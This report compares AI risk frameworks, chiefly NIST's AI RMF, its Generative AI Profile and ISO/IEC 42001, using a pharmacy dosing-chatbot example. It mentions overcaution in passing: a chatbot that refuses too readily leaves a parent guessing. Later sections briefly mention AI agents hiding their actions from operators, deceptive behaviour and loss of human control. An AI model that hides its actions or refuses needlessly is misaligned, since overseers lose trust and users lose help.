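# AI risk assessment frameworks and the mitigations they recommend, compared

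## What an AI risk framework is and which ones are widely used

An AI risk framework is a published method for working out how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and what to do about it. Governments, standards bodies, security groups and AI developers have written them. A company might use one to decide whether a program that ranks job applicants is fit for use, what to change first, and who signs off on the remaining risks. Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety and corporate risk management.

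The term "risk management" is used loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collected 831 mitigations (actions that reduce the likelihood or severity of a risk) from 13 documents and found the term applied to very different actions. The paper warns that an organisation could do almost anything and call it risk management. It also cites a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, which asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. "Enterprise risk management" drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%.

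### The steps most frameworks share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, compared several AI risk frameworks in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* and concluded that all followed a similar process. An earlier OECD report, *Advancing accountability in AI*, summarised the process in four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. It can be divided further into six steps, in which an organisation sets the scope, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk, chooses mitigations, judges the risk that remains, and monitors the system in use.

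The clearest short account of the reasoning is not about AI at all. It is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards for any kind of product. Its procedure carries over well to a small case. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines sold without a prescription, and the worry is that it will give somebody the wrong dose. (The figures below are invented.)

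The chain begins by writing down who will use the chatbot and for what. Guide 51 includes vulnerable users and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. The chain intends the chatbot to explain the leaflet in the box, but parents will also ask how much medicine to give a feverish toddler, and some customers will ask about prescription drugs. The scope should include both. Before testing, the chain should also set the acceptance criterion, the level of risk it will tolerate, and name the person who sets it. For example, the chief pharmacist might choose one dangerous overdose in ten years. Managers who choose the criterion after seeing the test results tend to pick one that the results meet.

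The next step is to identify the hazards, or potential sources of harm. The obvious one is that a language model can state a false dose in a confident tone. It might also confuse two products with similar names, mix up milligrams and millilitres, or fail to ask whether the customer is already taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug.

In Guide 51 the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, on how often the hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose customers ask 100,000 dosing questions a month, one answer in 2,000 gives a dangerously high dose, and one reader in ten acts on such an answer without checking the leaflet. Then

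100,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/10 = 5

people a month take a dangerous dose. Severity is the other half of the estimate, and it is high, since an overdose of a common painkiller such as paracetamol can destroy the liver. Evaluation means holding the estimate against the criterion. Five a month against one in ten years is not close.

ISO/IEC rank mitigations in order of priority. A designer should first remove the hazard by changing the product, then add guards, and only then rely on information for the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the same order for high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) explains. For the pharmacy, changing the design would mean having the model copy doses from a table that pharmacists have checked instead of composing them. A guard would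 be a filter that blocks any dose missing from the table. The last option would be small print telling customers to read the leaflet, which is the cheapest of the three measures and probably the one most websites already have.

Suppose that the redesign cuts dangerous answers to one in 200,000. The same multiplication now gives 0.05 people a month, or six in ten years. This remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still six times what the chief pharmacist will accept, so the chain repeats the process and perhaps passes every question about a child to a human pharmacist. It also has to watch for new risks that the mitigations create, since a chatbot that refuses too readily leaves the parent to guess. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 test answers without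 a single dangerous one. Few organisations test on that scale, and in practice much of the estimating is judgement.

The chain then monitors the system because the estimate holds only for the model it tested and the customers it had in mind. A software update can change the model and a bad flu season the mix of customers, so staff keep reading the logs and complaints and reopen the assessment when they find a change.

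### Two meanings of risk

The pharmacy example involved counting injured customers. A risk manager could follow the same six steps but count something else, because the field uses two definitions of risk.

Guide 51 uses a definition from product safety, in which risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. ISO 31000, the general standard titled *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be good or bad. ISO wrote the standard for people who "create and protect value in organizations", and it covers the risk that organisations face.

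Under the ISO 31000 definition, the pharmacy assesses risk against its own objectives, which might be to cut the cost of its telephone line and keep its licence. A wrong dose matters to the extent that it affects those objectives, through a lawsuit, a fine or a newspaper story. A customer who falls ill and never connects the illness with the chatbot costs the chain nothing. Savings on the telephone line count in the same assessment as a positive effect. Under the Guide 51 definition, harm to the customer counts whether or not anybody complains, and the savings are not part of the risk, though they may be considered later, when somebody decides how much risk is tolerable.

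Under ISO 31000, a company can make its customers' safety an objective, and if it does so in earnest, it will end up with much the same list of risks as under the Guide 51 definition. The difficulty for a regulator is that the company can choose other objectives. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, sees "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and holds that standards supporting the AI Act must do the latter. The Act accordingly uses the Guide 51 definition. The Commission has listed the definition of risk among the points on which two international AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, do not match the Act.

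The product-safety definition also has a gap. Under the strict terms of Guide 51, a person whom a hiring program unfairly rejects has not been harmed, because they have suffered no injury to health or property. EU lawmakers closed this gap by covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety. European standards bodies are doing the same in their draft standard on AI risk management, which also covers risks to rights, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a trade union publication.

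Some frameworks fall in between. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its definition from ISO 31000 but describes risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) includes both positive and negative consequences, and its examples of negative ones are threats to civil liberties and rights, which are losses to the public. The glossary to the OECD's 2026 guidance on responsible AI takes an "outward-facing" view that is broader than a product-safety engineer's, because it counts harm a company is linked to through its suppliers and customers as well as harm the company causes itself.

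Both definitions leave open how much risk is too much. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by "the current values of society" and include cost-effectiveness among the factors that may determine it. Someone has to decide what society's values are in each case. The chief pharmacist decided in the pharmacy, but who decides elsewhere depends largely on what kind of document the framework is.

### The kinds of framework

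There are a great many AI risk frameworks. The OECD matched 18 laws, standards and codes to the first step of its guidance alone, but cautioned that the match is "not an equivalency framework", since their scope and content vary. The most widely used frameworks fall into a few kinds, which differ mainly in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

| Kind | Framework | In one line |
|---|---|---|
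| Voluntary guidance | NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | Actions under four headings: govern, map, measure, manage |
| Voluntary guidance | China's AI Safety Governance Framework | A table of risks with measures set against them |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for the way an organisation manages its AI |
| Law | EU AI Act, Article 9 | A duty on providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life |
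| Binding government policy | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A scored questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions |
| Security catalogue | OWASP's lists for AI applications | The main weaknesses of software built on language models |
| Security catalogue | MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use against AI systems |
| Security guidance | NIST's Cyber AI Profile | NIST's general cybersecurity framework, applied to AI |
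| Developers' own policies | Safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards or a halt |

A company can drop voluntary guidance at any time, unless a customer has written it into a contract. With a certifiable standard, an outside auditor checks the organisation against a list of requirements and issues a certificate. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system, though it is easily mistaken for an assessment of a particular product. Security catalogues are narrower than the other types. They mostly cover people who attack or abuse a system, so they would largely miss an honest mistake about a child's dose. Developers' policies are promises that a company makes about its own models and can rewrite.

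### Which ones organisations use

A framework may be popular because people cite it, organisations follow it, or the law requires it. Surveys rarely distinguish between these reasons.

The best figures come from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran with the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment answered for about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the regulations they said had influenced their organisation's decisions on responsible AI. The EU's general data protection law, which is not an AI framework, came first at 60%, followed by the EU AI Act at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36%, the NIST framework at 33% and the OECD's AI principles at 16%. Another 12% named no influence.

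These are shares of organisations that report any influence, so a firm that borrowed one checklist from NIST counts the same as a firm that rebuilt its procedures around the NIST framework. Nobody in China took part, so the figures don't show how far Chinese companies follow their own government's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework were new options in this round, so there is no trend for either. The survey also doesn't show which of the two influences more organisations, because the three-point difference is within the margin of error for a sample of 500, even assuming the sample was random.

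In the same survey, 63% of respondents chose regulatory compliance as an AI risk relevant to them and 37% chose their organisation's reputation, compared with 30% for equity and fairness and 7% for physical safety. The physical safety figure is low partly because few companies run AI that could physically injure anyone. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from people who think of risk first in terms of their own organisation's objectives.

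A smaller but more detailed source on the companies that build AI is a set of voluntary reports from twenty organisations, which the OECD published in April 2025. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, their approaches to classifying risk broadly align with the OECD's own principles and the EU AI Act, and the developers of highly capable models report using capability thresholds. The organisations chose to take part and described their own practices to the OECD, which wrote the principles.

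Surveys by professional associations have larger samples but ask more about activity than about particular frameworks. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 for IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). In that survey, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to running a full programme. An organisation can also follow a framework on paper for a long time before testing whether it can shut down an AI system. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which covered auditors, security staff and similar professions, only 12% worked somewhere with a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system that goes wrong.

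Vendors' figures circulate widely but are weaker evidence. AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, reported that 49% of surveyed organisations were "aligning" with the NIST framework, well above the 33% in the McKinsey survey who said it influenced them at all. Different samples may explain some of the difference, as may the vagueness of "aligning". *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) comes from Schellman, a firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Of the 525 American professionals it surveyed, 74% described their organisation as ready for an AI audit, but Schellman judged that only 27% were. The gap may well be real, but Schellman has a commercial interest in reporting one because it sells services to close it.

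## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

The NIST framework, which a third of the organisations in the McKinsey survey named as an influence, is a free and voluntary document of just over 40 pages. Congress directed NIST to write it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. It covers any kind of AI in any sector, so a bank can use it for a credit model and a pharmacy chain for a chatbot. Because it has to suit such different uses, it mostly covers how an organisation should make decisions, with little on what those decisions should be. In 2024 NIST added a much more specific companion document for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, with 212 suggested actions.

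### Four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories

The first part of the framework defines risk and describes seven qualities of a trustworthy system, roughly accuracy, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The second part, the core, lists results that an organisation should be able to show. NIST sorts them under four headings, which it calls functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
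|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policy, gives named people responsibility for AI risk, and prepares for failures by suppliers | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, treats the most serious risks first and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

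A category is a broad result, and a subcategory is a narrower one, usually stated in one sentence. For instance, the second Measure category is that the organisation evaluates its systems for the qualities of trustworthy AI. Its 13 subcategories include ones for safety (Measure 2.6), security (2.7), privacy (2.10) and fairness (2.11).

This list covers most of the work of the pharmacy chain from the previous section. The chain would record who will use the chatbot, including parents of toddlers with fevers, under Map 1.1. The estimate of five dangerous doses a month belongs under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of each impact. NIST expects an initial decision at the end of Map on whether to build the system. If the chain goes ahead, it tests the chatbot in conditions like those on its website (Measure 2.3) and gives customers a way to report problems (Measure 3.3). It then decides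 whether to launch (Manage 1.1), records the residual risk (Manage 1.4) and makes somebody responsible for switching the chatbot off if it doesn't work as intended (Manage 2.4). Govern applies throughout, and Govern 2.3, for example, makes the chain's executives responsible for decisions about risk.

NIST lets organisations take the functions in any order and use only some of the subcategories, though most would start with Map once their governance is in place.

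A subcategory describes an outcome but not how to achieve it, so NIST publishes an online companion, the Playbook, with suggested actions for each one. In NIST's *Manage*, the entry for Manage 1.1 explains that AI may be the wrong solution to a business problem and that an organisation should formally weigh the system's risks against its benefits. It then lists suggested actions. NIST tells users to borrow as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like.

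### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

The chief pharmacist in the example decided before testing that the chain would accept one dangerous overdose in ten years. The framework covers this kind of decision in Map 1.5, which calls for an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and NIST gives neither a figure nor a method for choosing one. NIST says organisations should follow any limits that already exist in law or in their sector. Where there are none, it says they should "define reasonable risk tolerance", but it does not define "reasonable".

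Other parts of the core depend on this tolerance figure. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation shows that the residual risk is within its tolerance. If the chief pharmacist had accepted up to ten overdoses a month, the original chatbot, with five, would have passed without redesign.

One passage does set a limit of sorts. In it, NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that presents "unacceptable negative risk", such as catastrophic risk or severe harm that is already occurring. A critic of the pharmacy could fairly argue that five overdoses a month is severe harm already occurring. But the passage gives no numbers, and each organisation judges whether its own system fits, because NIST has no inspectors to do so.

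NIST leaves out a figure for acceptable risk on the grounds that it depends heavily on the use. This is hard to dispute, since the framework has to serve both a music recommender and a tool for diagnosing cancer, and no single number would suit both. But a customer who learns that a company follows the framework still doesn't know how much risk the company accepts, and nothing in the core calls for the company to publish that figure. In 2023, NIST also had no evidence that organisations using the framework end up with safer systems, and it listed evaluations of the framework's effectiveness among its future activities.

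### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the general framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST released *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that President Biden had ordered the profile in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still publishes the profile.

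It opens with 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone, better known as hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, hate speech, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
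| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, weaker performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or grow emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
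| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted |

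NIST listed only risks that had empirical evidence behind them in mid-2024 and left out those it considered speculative. Parts of the discussion are now dated, including the part on biological weapons, which relies on studies of models that are now several generations old. Those studies found that the models gave little more help than a search engine.

Most of the document is a long table of suggested actions, grouped by the framework's subcategories. Four of the rows, with the wording shortened, show how the table works.

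| Action ID | Suggested action | Risk tags | Actor tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them as part of the go/no-go decision on deployment | CBRN; confabulation; dangerous content | Governance and oversight |
| GV-1.3-007 | Make a plan for halting a system whose risk is unacceptable | CBRN; information security; information integrity | Governance and oversight |
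| MP-2.3-003 | Fact-check generated information, especially when it comes from several sources or unknown ones | Information integrity | AI development; domain experts; testing |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set the criteria for switching a system off, and review them regularly | Information security | AI deployment; governance and oversight; operation and monitoring |

In the ID, GV stands for Govern, 1.3 is the subcategory and 002 means the second action listed there. (MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage.) The risk tags show which of the 12 listed risks the action addresses. The actor tasks show what kind of work the action belongs to, and "governance and oversight" refers to the work of senior management and the board. NIST assigns these tasks to a whole subcategory, so they are only a rough guide to who should carry out a particular action.

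GV-1.3-002 is the closest the profile comes to an acceptance criterion. An organisation that follows it will set thresholds based on measurements of the system's capabilities and risks, and consult them before launch. This is better than launching first and reviewing complaints afterwards. But the row doesn't specify a threshold, what to measure or how large the test should be. The chief pharmacist's threshold of one overdose in ten years and a score of 90% on a general medical quiz would both count.

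GV-1.3-007 has a similar gap. A plan to halt a system needs a trigger, someone with the authority to act on it, and a way to tell users, but the profile covers these in other rows. MG-2.4-004 covers the trigger, MG-2.4-002 covers passing an incident up to the people who can act, and MG-2.4-001 covers telling users. GV-1.7-001 adds that the organisation should be technically able to deactivate the system. None of the five rows calls for a rehearsal, and ISACA's survey suggests that rehearsals are rare.

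### Filtering the table for confabulation

The table has so many rows that the natural way to use it is to pick a risk and filter for its tag. The pharmacy's main worry is false doses, so the obvious tag to choose is confabulation, which appears on 18 rows.

| Action ID | Suggested action, shortened |
|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set thresholds for the go/no-go decision |
| GV-4.1-001 | Keep improving the way the organisation measures risk, and document how the system works |
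| GV-5.1-002 | Document for users, before they start, how they will interact with the system |
| MS-2.3-001 | Look at benchmark scores when choosing a model to adapt |
| MS-2.3-002 | Check claims about a model's abilities with validated methods |
| MS-2.3-004 | Test in a purpose-built environment, such as NIST's own Dioptra software |
| MS-2.5-001 | Do not generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests |
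| MS-2.5-003 | Check the sources and citations in the system's answers |
| MS-2.6-005 | Confirm that the system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors |
| MS-2.9-001 | Apply techniques that help explain the model's outputs |
| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the error in the test measures themselves |
| MS-3.2-001 | Set up a process for spotting new risks, with outside advice |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios |
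| MG-2.2-009 | Consider responsible uses of synthetic data |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire models that perform outside set limits |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system after launch, and check that the monitoring works |
| MG-4.1-004 | Use active learning, a machine-learning technique, to find cases where the model fails |
| MG-4.3-002 | Keep a record of errors, near-misses and harm |

Much of this is good advice. Following MS-2.5-001 and MS-4.2-002 would keep the chain from launching on the basis of a high score in a pharmacists' licensing exam. NIST warns that passing a test designed for humans does not show that a model is reliable in that field. The near-miss record would include the case of the parent who noticed the wrong dose in time.

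But nearly all the rows are ways to find out how often the chatbot is wrong. Only MG-3.2-009 deals directly with a model that fails, by retraining or retiring it, though MS-2.3-001 may help the chain pick a better one at the start. The 18 rows include none of the three mitigations the pharmacy used in the example: a table of checked doses, a filter for unlisted doses and a human pharmacist for the hard questions.

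All three have near equivalents elsewhere in the profile, under other tags. MG-3.2-005 covers filters that block false content, and its tags include information integrity and harmful bias but not confabulation. MG-3.2-008 covers human review in settings where models do poorly, under human-AI configuration. MG-3.1-001 includes grounding, which means tying a model's answers to a trusted source, under value chain and intellectual property. Even MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking, has only the information integrity tag, as does MP-2.3-001, on comparing the system's answers with known correct ones.

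The pharmacy could add information integrity to its filter. That tag is on 73 rows and would bring the selection to 86, about 40% of the table. Many of the added rows deal with matters such as watermarks on synthetic images, and the wider selection would still leave out the human reviewer.

The table also has small inconsistencies that would cause errors in a spreadsheet. The CBRN tag on GV-1.3-007, the plan to halt, is worded differently from the tag on most other rows, so a search for the exact usual wording would miss it. The first action under Govern 4.3 has a misplaced hyphen in its ID. The tags are a reasonable place to start, but somebody has to read the whole table once, which probably takes an afternoon.

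### What the table leaves out

Secondary sources give different totals for the actions in the profile. Counting every row with its own ID yields 212, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

These rows cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The other 23 include some of the most important for deciding whether a system is safe enough. The profile has no actions for Map 1.5 (setting the risk tolerance), Map 3.5 (human oversight), Measure 2.4 (monitoring a system in use), Manage 1.1 (deciding whether to proceed) or Manage 1.4 (recording residual risk). Actions in other subcategories fill some of these gaps, as GV-1.3-002 does for the decision to proceed. NIST also states that the general framework and the Playbook still apply to generative AI, but a team that works from the profile alone could easily miss this and never write down its risk tolerance.

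The selection of actions follows the interests of the public working group that advised NIST. The group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, the disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (where a piece of content came from and who has altered it). Provenance comes up in more than thirty of the actions, although tracking it is useful mainly against deepfakes and would be of little help to a customer given a wrong dose. Only four rows have the environmental tag. The number of rows for a risk therefore reflects what the working group discussed and is a poor guide to the risk's seriousness.

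The profile also does not rank its actions by importance. Writing terms of service (GV-4.2-001) has the same standing in the table as planning how to halt a dangerous system. The profile does not estimate costs or identify a minimum set of actions for a small firm that can afford ten but not two hundred.

### GovAI's comments and the final text

NIST received this complaint before it finished the profile. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research centre in Oxford, responded to the draft that May in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*. They noted that NIST had marked most subcategories as "foundational", which left several hundred foundational actions. They suggested marking each action as core or non-core, and sorting the actions by how mature the organisation and the technology had to be, because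 some actions relied on methods of labelling AI content that were not ready for use.

NIST did neither. It also dropped the "foundational" label, so the final table has less ranking than the draft, though the action tables shrank from about 50 pages to 35. The choice is defensible because priorities vary by use. Watermarking, for example, is central for an image generator and irrelevant to the pharmacy. But NIST could still have marked a few actions that nearly everyone needs, such as setting a launch threshold and having a way to switch the system off.

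On individual actions, the final text comes closer to what Murray and colleagues wanted. They asked for dedicated whistleblower protection, staged release (giving a model to a few users before the public), and a process to track emerging risks. The final profile has an action on each, in GV-2.1-005, MG-1.3-001 and MS-3.2-001. Many other people commented on the draft, so the match does not prove that NIST was responding to these comments.

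NIST adopted less of what the researchers requested about who is in charge of managing risk. The final text has no action for setting up a board risk committee, appointing a chief risk officer or creating a risk register, which is a central list of risks and their assessments. GV-1.3-005, on keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, is close to a register. The researchers also asked for numerical or semi-numerical estimates of the main risks, but the final text has no general action for these. They wanted thresholds to be more prominent too, but NIST only moved the action on thresholds from one Govern subcategory to another and added the words "or assurance criteria", which did little to make it more prominent.

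NIST acted on only some of the comments on its list of risks. In the April draft, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST had asked whether to sort the 12 risks into groups. The final version offers a possible grouping into technical faults, misuse and effects on society, but only in a footnote. Murray and colleagues had pointed out that toxic content and violent content overlapped, and NIST removed much of the overlap by grouping hateful material with violent content. They had also objected that supply chain problems are causes of other risks and not risks in their own right, but NIST kept those problems on the list.

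Murray and colleagues proposed six further risks: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure when many organisations rely on one flawed model, loss of human control over AI, and election interference. NIST added none of them as a separate entry, though it mentions some in passing. Its rule against speculative risks may explain why it left out loss of control. The draft definition of human-AI configuration included misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, alongside people's tendency to trust machines too much. Murray and colleagues thought this was too much for one entry. NIST cut the misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour without creating an entry for them, so the final list has no tag for problems such as an AI agent hiding its actions from its operators.

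### The revision and the framework's legal weight

NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework. It had always planned to review the text, with a formal review due by 2028, but the White House has since asked for specific changes. According to a notice on the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary*, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice gives no release date, and NIST will update the Playbook only after the framework.

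Of the subjects the notice lists for removal, diversity features most in the core. The Govern 3 category is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risk, and Map 1.2 includes the demographic diversity of the team. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, though Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. Misinformation appears mainly in the Generative AI Profile, as part of the definition of information integrity. The notice concerns the framework and does not mention the profile. If NIST made the same cuts there, it would have to rework information integrity, a risk tagged on a third of the rows. The notice does not list bias or discrimination for removal, so the fairness subcategory may well remain.

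NIST is extending the framework to critical infrastructure. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will suggest practices for infrastructure operators to consider when they use AI, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A concept note comes before a draft, so operators don't yet have a table of actions to work from. NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile builds on its cybersecurity framework. NIST also publishes tables that match its AI framework to ISO standards.

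Under a federal order of September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's long-standing landing page for its AI work under a new title. At the end of September, the page's menu still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The framework still applies to a simple program for sorting job applications, and the new term does not mean that NIST has shifted its focus to machines more intelligent than people.

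Although the framework is voluntary, some states have attached legal consequences to it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI originally had a similar defence for companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed that act in 2025, so a company should check the current statute before relying on the defence.

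It is unclear what would count as substantial compliance with the profile, because NIST made its 212 suggested actions optional, said that not all of them apply to everyone, and set no minimum for compliance. A Texas court would have to decide how many actions are enough and which ones matter. A company's best evidence would probably be its records of the thresholds it set, the tests it ran and its reasons for skipping other suggested actions. Because the Texas defence refers to the most recent version of the profile, any change NIST makes during the federal government's current revisions would also change what companies in Texas have to show.

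## ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A company can pay an outside auditor to assess whether it meets the standard, and it receives a certificate if it passes. With the NIST framework, a company judges for itself how well it has applied the guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is 51 pages long and, unlike NIST's framework, costs money.

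The certificate covers an AI management system. The standard itself, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example held a certificate, an auditor would have confirmed that the chain sets a criterion for acceptable risk, assesses its chatbot against that criterion, chooses mitigations and has a manager sign for the residual risk, but not that the chatbot gives the right dose. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical machines, states that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system.

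ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company that already follows one of those has done much of the work of adopting it. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, began by matching the new requirements to its existing management systems. Its information security staff were already rating risks by likelihood and impact.

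### The risk clauses

Under clause 4.3, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and writes the decision down. The risk clauses then apply within that scope. ISO uses "shall" to mark a requirement, and auditors check whether the organisation meets the requirements marked this way.

**6.1.1, planning and risk criteria.** The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The chief pharmacist's limit of one dangerous overdose in ten years would be such a criterion. ISO, like NIST, gives no figure, but a company must set criteria to be certified. The standard defines risk much as ISO 31000 does, but a note allows an organisation to adopt its sector's definition and mentions the one in Guide 51, so two certified companies may define risk differently.

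**6.1.2, risk assessment.** The organisation designs an assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. It identifies risks that "aid or prevent" its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and estimates their likelihood where it can. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The weak point is the identification step, because it depends on the organisation's objectives. If the chain's only AI objective is a cheaper telephone line, its staff might never list a wrong dose as a risk, and so would not assess the consequences for individuals.

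**6.1.3, risk treatment.** The organisation chooses how to treat each risk and which controls (ISO's word for mitigations) it needs. It compares those controls with a reference list in Annex A, records the result in the Statement of Applicability, and writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk. Clause 6.1.3 lacks Guide 51's order of priority, so the chain could propose small print as its main control, and the auditor would need another ground for objecting.

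**6.1.4, impact assessment.** The organisation assesses how the AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. For the chain, this includes effects on the parent who asks about a feverish toddler. The organisation has to consider the results in its risk assessment, which should reveal the risk of a wrong dose if the work under clause 6.1.2 missed it. The clause numbers do not set the order of work. The organisation documents the results but decides who else may see them.

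Clauses 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4 have nearly the same titles as the last three planning clauses, but clause 6 requires the organisation to design its processes, and clause 8 requires it to carry them out and keep the records. An auditor can therefore identify a company that has written a procedure but never used it. Under 8.2 and 8.4, the organisation repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. A new version of the chatbot's language model ought to count as a significant change. Under 8.3, the organisation puts the treatment plan into effect, checks that it works and revises it if it doesn't.

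### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, usually counted as nine control objectives. NIST uses the same control names in a table that maps its own framework to the standard.

| Group | Controls | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy and reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigning roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
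| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documenting data, tools, computing power and people |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Requirements, testing, deployment, monitoring and event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquiring data, checking its quality, recording its origin and preparing it |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Instructions for users, and telling people about incidents |
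| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping a system to its intended use |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities with suppliers |

Most of these controls call for a process or a document. A.6.2.4, for example, covers the verification and validation of an AI system, but the organisation chooses the tests and the pass mark. None of the 38 controls specifies a table of checked doses, a filter for unlisted doses or a pharmacist to take the hard questions, so the chain would have to add those itself, as clause 6.1.3 requires when Annex A is not enough. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risk, criticises the standard for having no technical list of the ways AI fails and no method of scoring a system's risk. That criticism is fair as far as it goes. Annex A won't prompt anyone to test whether the chatbot confuses milligrams with millilitres, though it does help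 a company notice that it forgot to deal with suppliers.

An organisation need not adopt every control. In the Statement of Applicability, it lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Acceptable reasons for excluding a control include finding no need for it in the risk assessment and having no outside requirement, such as a law or contract, to adopt it.
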